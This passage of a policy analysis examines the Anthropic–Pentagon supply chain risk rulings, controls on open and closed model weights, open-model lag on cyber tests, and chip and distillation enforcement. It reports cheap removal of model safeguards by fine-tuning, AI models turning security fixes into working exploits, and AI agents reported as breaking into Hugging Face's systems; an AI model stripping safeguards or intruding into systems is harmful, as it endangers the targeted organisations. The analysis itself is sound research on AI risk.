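On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin noted that the threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

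Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two similarly worded laws, each of which allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from certain work. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

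| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the system or product | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
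| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |

Both laws require the defense secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither supports the total ban on business that Hegseth had announced. According to a Mondaq summary of the California ruling, the government conceded that he had no authority to impose it. The Pentagon did order its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days, and it barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

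### The ruling for Anthropic

The Pentagon's case in California rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its technology chief. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The undisputed evidence before the Northern District of California was that Anthropic could do neither.

Once Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't see the requests, alter the model or shut it down. An update requires a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The two limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

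The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

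Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before it acted. She also held that open disagreement over contract terms didn't make Anthropic a supply chain risk under § 3252. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

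### The ruling for the Pentagon

In April, the three appeals judges who ruled on the other designation had already refused to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

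In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating how the product works. RedState, a conservative news site, quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic does so "with noble intentions". In his view, whether the statute applies depends on what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive.

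The majority also relied on Claude's refusals of requests from government users and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed use of the model in a military operation abroad. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January.

Lin's order makes both incidents look less serious. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some requests refused because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised a question about the military operation with a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

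By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

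Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to RedState, she concluded from the surrounding words that "manipulate" means subversive or deceptive interference. On that reading, a company that openly enforces known limits on its own product isn't a supply chain risk.

The majority has a point that "any person" includes suppliers who aren't enemies. But its reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse something, and if that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

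On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings in which a smaller panel had sided with the executive.

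In the meantime, Anthropic's win in California doesn't help contractors much. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the § 4713 order as binding.

### Who should limit military use

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk for soldiers even if it means no harm. Katsas similarly thought the president and the defense secretary should weigh the risks that an overly restricted model might fail during an operation and that an unrestricted one might choose the wrong targets.

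The best evidence for this view is a declaration by Michael. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon was right to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond the limits.

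Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas". He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law doesn't account for what AI makes possible. Reliability is partly a technical judgement, which the company that trains and tests a model is well placed to make. But the surveillance argument is about what the law should be, and a developer has no special authority on that question.

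The image sorter shows how much the words "all lawful uses" matter. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would probably allow the sorter if analysts choose the targets, but it would prohibit an American force from connecting the sorter directly to guns. Senior officials could approve such a system under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so the dispute was partly about weapons that the Pentagon's own rules permit.

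Michael has described Anthropic's terms as much broader than that. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a television interview on 20 November in which he said the terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. This doesn't fit with Lin's account that Anthropic had given up everything except the two limits, or with RedState's report that the company allows weapons development. Anthropic does train Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

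The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. A limit that only one supplier insists on mostly changes who gets the contract, so anyone who wants to keep AI from choosing whom to kill needs a law or a treaty.

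### What foreign customers can rely on

In June, Anthropic cut off two models worldwide. Because it was running the models itself, it could disconnect a customer such as a Toronto law firm at once. It had no such control over the military's own copy on the Pentagon's systems, and Freedom Bunker reports that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

The government's power over the company was also uneven. A single letter stopped Anthropic from serving customers it wanted to keep, but Hegseth's threats and the designations didn't make it drop the two limits. However, the government never tried to force it to do so under the Defense Production Act.

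Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that their contracts gave them no remedy. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France raised the matter over lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it.

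Woodward and Rogoyski don't treat this dependence as an emergency, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failings such as default passwords and missing updates, which a country can fix without the newest model. But the danger grows as models become more important to defence.

It is harder to show that the letter drove customers away. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But OpenRouter is only one platform, and Chinese models are also cheaper, so the figure is weak evidence of the letter's effect.

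Few countries can train a leading model, and many "sovereign" projects start from a model made in another country. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base.

The Pentagon's experience supports Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to keep control of where models run, because a copy on the customer's own machines kept working during a dispute with its developer. An ally that wanted the same protection for a closed American model would have to persuade the developer to provide a copy. If Washington applied the reasoning of the June letter, the ally would also need an American licence for that copy and for each new version.

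## Whether base-model controls survive open weights

Allies and rivals that can't get a copy of a closed American model can download an open one that is usually a few months less advanced. A control on closed weights therefore keeps a capability from an armed force only until some developer releases the weights of a comparable model, and nobody can undo that release.

Suppose a US developer finishes a closed model in January, and a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally good one in July. An armed force that needs four months to adapt a model could field the result in May if it had the closed weights, or in November if it had to wait for the open ones. A control that keeps the closed weights from the force therefore delays it by six months. If a model that was already public in January would have been good enough, the control doesn't delay the force.

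The image sorter is probably in that position. Its base model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in early 2026, took almost as many, 5.8 × 10^24. Better open models have appeared since.

### How far behind open models are

To measure the lag, researchers usually find the closed model that an open model matches and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests individual models in several fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyberattacks. The newest measurement, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*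 and also covers only cyberattacks.

| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available, averaged since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Cyber, software, maths, science and abstract reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
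| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about that much, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November, so closed models passed Kimi's score between five and eight months before Kimi came out. The index's uncertainty range for Kimi also includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

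CAISI's eight-month figure conflicts with DeepSeek's account. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek put V4 Pro roughly level with the American models of early 2026, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda and cites an independent index on which the gap between the US and China has stayed steady instead of widening.

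National Law Review reports the six-month figure and names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as the model GLM-5.2 matched. But Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, just over four months later. The six months may instead be the time from Opus 4.6's release to CAISI's assessment.

The choice of tests also affects the result. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train towards a public test, knowingly or not. According to the post, private tests might also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may serve them badly.

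AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on multi-step simulated attacks. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. It also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large gains in April 2026.

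A later joint test suggests they hadn't by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 browser flaws, those American models gained full control of the program about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

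For the image sorter, vision tests matter more. Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and found that open models were about seven months behind. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so an open model seven months behind can still be far better than anything available a year earlier.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and AISI measured 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for most of 2025. Both suggest that the lag has shrunk. But Epoch AI's general figure was about three months in October 2025 and slightly longer in May 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a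 model on a stronger model's answers).

About half a year seems a fair working estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models on the most demanding tasks. The lag can be useful in cybersecurity. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can run something similar without safeguards. The lag is less useful to an army facing a better image sorter, because the army can't patch its buildings and vehicles the way defenders patch software.

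### What publication makes permanent

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up a host's power to monitor use, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a newsletter post on Chinese technology policy, adds that withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect because copies would stay online.

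This is a good argument for caution. Publishing a model that turns out to be dangerous creates a permanent danger, while delaying one that turns out to be harmless deprives users of only a few months of benefit.

The argument against publication is weaker when another developer is about to publish. If a competitor would release an equally capable model three months later, a mistaken release gives attackers that capability three months earlier, but they would have gained it permanently anyway. A rule against publication therefore achieves much more if it covers every developer near the open frontier. According to Transpacifica, Chinese companies supply practically all the up-to-date open language models, so the United States couldn't do much by restricting only its own.

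### Limits on publication

The simplest response is to forbid publication above some level of capability. Toh and Jain would do this for the top tier of their access scheme. They judge a system by its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in the field where people use it, and its stated purpose and safety record. They then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so calling a powerful model educational would not make it eligible for publication.

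Under this scheme, the finished image sorter would probably belong in the top tier because of its military use, but its base model would not, since far more capable models exist. A developer could publish the base model, and an armed force could then privately turn it into the restricted sorter without asking anyone to assign it a tier.

A fixed limit would also cover more developers every year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. If governments set a limit today and never raised it, they would eventually have to stop small companies and university groups, as well as a few large developers, from publishing models. If they did raise it, the limit would only delay the publication of more capable models.

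Özcan and colleagues prefer to release models in tiers, with openness depending on a risk assessment. Developers could share more capable models under suitable conditions, but would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks. Tiered release better suits a field where a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking. It also gives a cautious developer an option short of refusing all access.

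The difficulty is getting developers to apply similar standards. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent one with hardly any testing. Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If tiers are voluntary, everyone can get the weights of a dangerous model as soon as the least careful developer capable of building one publishes it.

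Limited downloads, often suggested for the middle tiers, are also fragile. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A limited download might work for a few laboratories with good security, but each new recipient is another place the weights could leak from, a risk that hosted access avoids.

### Controlling hardware instead

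Gomes argues that governments should leave models open and put the controls in the chips. He thinks that if governments restrict weights without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI and might not reduce the danger much.

He also argues that a ban on open weights would be unfair, because it would hurt countries without AI chips far more than it would hurt the United States. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A country without such chips can't train a large model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to its own language or public services.

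Some of the evidence for displacement is weak. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. But employees ignoring office rules to save time are a poor guide to what an armed force or criminal group would do if it couldn't get the weights of a leading model. The smuggling of advanced chips is more relevant, because the buyers took legal risks to get round a national restriction.

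Under his proposal, chips would produce a signed record of the training they do and would limit how much computing anyone could do without such a record. This might catch someone building a new large model or running one for millions of users, but it would hardly affect the image sorter, which needs about 29 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. A limit low enough to catch that job would also catch thousands of students and small firms, and the armed force could use chips made before the rule. Gomes accepts that older hardware is a problem and reports that people already run compressed models on ordinary computers.

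So hardware controls are less compatible with open weights than he suggests, because the controls would mainly restrict who can train the next large model.

### The encryption precedent

Opponents of restrictions on open weights can point to US export controls on encryption. For most of the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption much like a weapon, and companies could generally sell only weakened products abroad. A common limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. By 1997, a network of ordinary computers could try them all within hours. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try.

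The controls failed to contain the software. PGP, a strong encryption program by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, spread over the internet in 1991. MIT Press later printed its source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Foreign companies sold strong encryption of their own, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the controls had required for exported software, which let attackers break connections that should have been secure.

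Model weights, like the encryption program PGP, cost almost nothing to copy and can't be stopped at a border. A government that tried to recall a published model would do no better than the US government did when it investigated Phil Zimmermann, PGP's creator, for three years and then dropped the case. Under a later compromise, Americans could publish encryption source code online from 2000 if they notified the government, and China now proposes a similar rule for the weights of large models.

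But before publication, encryption programs and AI models differ in how many people can produce them. A skilled programmer can write a good encryption program from a textbook, so there were always many potential publishers. Training even the 70-billion-parameter model costs about $25 million, and only a few companies can build a model near the frontier. Governments could plausibly influence all of those companies.

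Encryption also doesn't become obsolete the way AI models do. Someone who got PGP in 1991 had most of what they needed to keep messages private for years, while someone with last year's AI model may lose to a defender with this year's. Delaying access was therefore nearly useless for encryption, but it can help against cyberattacks. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that can find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

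### How well safeguards last

Publishing model weights would be less risky if developers could build safeguards that persisted when users modified the model. The safeguards in common use don't. In 2023, researchers removed Llama 2's for less than $200, and Gomes reports a 2025 AISI finding that removal can take minutes. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning weakened them, and standard tests often missed the change.

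Closed models that customers can fine-tune have the same weakness. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. He concludes that restricting weights doesn't solve the basic problem, but a host can at least close the customer's account.

Some attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards. AISI's testers said safeguards barely impeded them when they used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for cyber tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test.

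Developers have had more success leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

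This is real progress, but training a model of that size on 300 million tokens costs only about $50 at the rental price used earlier. The test is therefore weak evidence of how filtering would hold up against a state with a serious budget. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson for a Bloomberg report that removing material on cyberattacks from training is a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

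Filtering works best when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. It would do little about the image sorter. A developer could remove every picture of a tank from the training data, but the armed force has its own pictures of tanks and was going to fine-tune on them anyway. Removing pictures of buildings and vehicles in general would make the model much less useful to everyone else.

Safeguards are so easy to remove that testing the model as released can be misleading. Toh and Jain would therefore test whether the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. If they don't, it is more useful to ask what the model can do without them.

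### What an open model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. An analyst identifies a threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then asks how much risk an open model adds. If a model gives someone instructions that a web search also finds, publishing it adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier research had not shown how much risk open models added.

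The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, also looked at marginal risk in 2024. According to Toh and Jain's summary of its report, the agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed.

The situation has changed a good deal for cyberattacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The same month, according to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19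 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Not all of this is marginal risk, because those hackers might have managed with another tool and attackers misuse closed models too. The clearest added risk is that nobody can cut off an attacker who runs the model privately. The AISI simulations had no active defenders, so they probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run network.

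Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He seems right about hospitals, many of which are slow to install available updates.

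A marginal-risk test also depends on which models are used for comparison. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attack code, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. An official who compared each new model only with the best one already public could approve every model because each increase seemed tolerable, even if the total increase over two years was very large. It would be safer to also compare each model with those public at a fixed date, such as the end of 2024, and to ask what defenders have done since.

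The result of the test is different for the image sorter. Armed forces can already download capable vision models or train their own narrow detectors, so one more open model of that size adds almost nothing to what they can do. A government applying the 2024 test could now reasonably restrict the open release of the strongest cyber models, but it would have little reason to restrict ordinary models because an army might adapt them.

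US policy doesn't follow that pattern. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

### Chinese developers hold back

In November 2026, several of the companies that had kept open models close behind closed ones began to release less. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba launched its new flagship model without releasing the weights, that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm.

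The Commerce Ministry's October draft also gave the companies a new reason to be careful, because it would ban exports of some tools for cyberattacks. The draft promises quick approval for new open releases, but Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice (quoted in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

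Alibaba's decision is the least convincing sign of restraint. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* shows that the company's largest model, Qwen3-Max, was already closed in 2025. In August 2026, Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* presented a later flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, as evidence of commitment to open weights. Three months later, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed but promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. A company that wants to sell access to its best model and attract developers with free smaller ones would do the same.

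A US House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) takes the commercial explanation further. It calls open-weight publication a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that "the monetization phase has begun". But profit doesn't explain why Tencent and Moonshot would make their models worse at something. Fear of the coming export rules and real concern about misuse both explain that better.

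The Chinese government hasn't settled the matter either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech and next called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. Transpacifica had suggested watching for companies that stop publishing their best models and for government-required limits in open ones. Alibaba's choice fits the first, but so far the cuts at Tencent and Moonshot look like the companies' own decisions, made while a rule was still in draft.

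American and Chinese developers are now both limiting access to their models' strongest cyber abilities, without any agreement to do so. That makes coordinated restraint look more feasible than it did in 2025, when many people assumed that Chinese companies would publish whatever they built. It also makes American controls somewhat more useful. Until now, open models have trailed the leading American models by nearly the same amount as Chinese models have. If Chinese companies keep their best models closed, open models will fall further behind even if China catches up with the United States.

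The restraint could easily break down, because it takes only one company to publish a strong model with its cyber abilities intact. Ding and Anderson don't list DeepSeek among the companies that cut theirs. To know how much the cuts achieved, outsiders would have to test the reduced models before and after further training.

Politics in Washington also works against base-model controls. The House committee's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative to Chinese open models, which could lead to the public release of more capable weights. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, and nobody gave her a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, the United States may see Chinese restraint as a chance to get further ahead.

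The November changes also don't affect the image sorter. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' ability to attack computers, but an artillery unit doesn't need that ability to read aerial pictures. One of Alibaba's promised smaller models might be good enough for that task.

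## How well each kind of control can be enforced

Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models before any rule required it. A government must check on developers or users to compel them, and how closely it can check depends a good deal on how many there are.

### Two hundred reviews a year

An export office with enough staff for 200 reviews a year (all numbers here are invented) could examine each of 20 base-model developers ten times a year. If it had to watch 20,000 companies and laboratories that adapt models, it could review 1% of them a year.

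At that rate, the office has a 4.9% chance of reviewing a given adapter at least once in five years (1 − 0.99^5). If 100 of the 20,000 adapters secretly served a hostile army, an office that chose at random would review one of them a year on average, and it might not recognise that adapter's purpose.

Good leads can raise the share of hostile projects that the office reviews well above 1%. If tips, customs records and bank reports point the office to companies that are 20 times as likely as average to be hostile, one review in ten will be of a hostile project. The office will then review 20 hostile projects a year, a fifth of the total.

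The example also makes upstream control look more effective than it is, because it counts reviews instead of harm prevented. The office could visit a developer every five weeks and find everything in order while an army abroad fine-tunes a model that the developer published last year. Reviewing a large developer also takes far more work than reviewing a small mapping contractor.

The approaches differ in more than the number of parties. The table compares how one government would have to enforce each one.

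| Control | Whom the government watches | What it can detect | Can it act before harm? | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A few chip designers and many resellers and data centres | Shipments and large sites, but rarely what the chips compute | Yes | Future supply, but not chips already abroad |
| Closed base models | A few developers | Large training runs and open sales of weights | Yes, until the weights leave | Nothing, once someone outside has a copy |
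| Fine-tuning | Thousands of adapters | Very little of what happens in private | Rarely | Very little, because the base model remains |
| Hosted access | A few large providers | What the providers record | Often | Future access |
| Sales to foreign armed forces | Every exporter | Contracts and careless buyers | Only if someone knows the buyer's purpose | Future trade with the buyer |
| Weapons review | Its own armed forces | Whatever its lawyers ask to see | Yes | Further use of the weapon |

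Control of closed base models works as well as the table suggests only while the weights stay with the companies that developed them. It therefore depends on how well a few companies protect their files, and on whether a rival can build a comparable model without them.

### Theft of weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND described five levels of security, according to the attackers that each level should stop:

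1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
3. criminal gangs and a company's own staff;
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking services;
5. those services' highest-priority operations.

A developer at security level 3 could keep out a ransomware gang but still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service, which might pass them to the army that an export control was meant to stop from getting them. RAND expected that reaching level 5 would take years and require government help.

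Defences have improved since then. In May 2025, Anthropic announced tighter protection for its strongest models, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It did not claim that this would stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The replay method that Rinberg and colleagues tested would slow down anyone trying to smuggle weights out inside a model's answers.

Attackers have also gained a lot from AI models, some free to download, that find and exploit software flaws. A criminal gang may now be able to attempt attacks that only a state could have managed in 2024. It is hard to tell which side has gained more, partly because developers have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

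The small number of developers helps most in protecting models from theft. A government could set a minimum security level for the largest models and hire specialists to try to break into each company several times a year. They would find some weaknesses before a thief did, which is far more useful than prosecuting the thief afterwards. According to the US Justice Department, a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He took technical documents, not weights, but convicting someone who stole a model would not recover it either.

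### Distillation

A rival can get some of a stronger closed model's ability without stealing anything. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Suppose it collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 operations, which would cost about $1,600 at the rental price used earlier. If the provider charged $10 per million tokens (an invented price), the answers would cost another $10,000.

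The rival gets only a partial copy for this money. It must already have a decent base model, and that model improves mostly on the kinds of questions the rival asked. But that may be enough if the rival wants only one skill, such as labelling vehicles in aerial pictures.

Distillation is hard to police because each request can look ordinary. If a rival spreads a million questions over 1,000 accounts for a month, it sends about 33 a day from each account, roughly as many as a busy office worker might. The provider has to notice that the accounts are linked, and it faces the same problem with a front company running a targeting project.

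In 2026, American developers accused several Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale, through accounts that hid who controlled them. The accused companies have generally rejected the charge or not answered it in detail. DeepSeek had replied to an earlier accusation by saying its model didn't learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, although the web pages it trained on may have included AI-written text.

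Both sides could be partly right. A provider can see patterns across user accounts that nobody else can, so its accusation deserves some weight. But providers compete with the companies they accuse, and they hold most of the evidence. A model whose output resembles a rival's isn't proof either, because it could have picked up the style from the large amount of AI-written text now on the web.

An export control on weights would not apply to distillation, since the weights never leave the provider's server. The provider can close accounts or sue for breach of its terms, but a lawsuit against a foreign company using false names is unlikely to succeed. Somebody therefore has to police a closed model's customers to stop its abilities from spreading, which removes much of the advantage of having only a few developers to watch.

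### A rule on the use of chips

The US rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, is the most ambitious recent attempt to enforce a restriction on use. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but many rented them in other countries' data centres. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

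The rule's licence requirement for chips going to countries such as Thailand or Brazil is an ordinary upstream control. The part on data centres depends on who uses the computing power, so it is a downstream control on an upstream input. As Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains, a new customer can make a chip's use subject to a licence even if the chip stays in the same rack.

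Officials can count chips, but someone still has to find out who is renting them.

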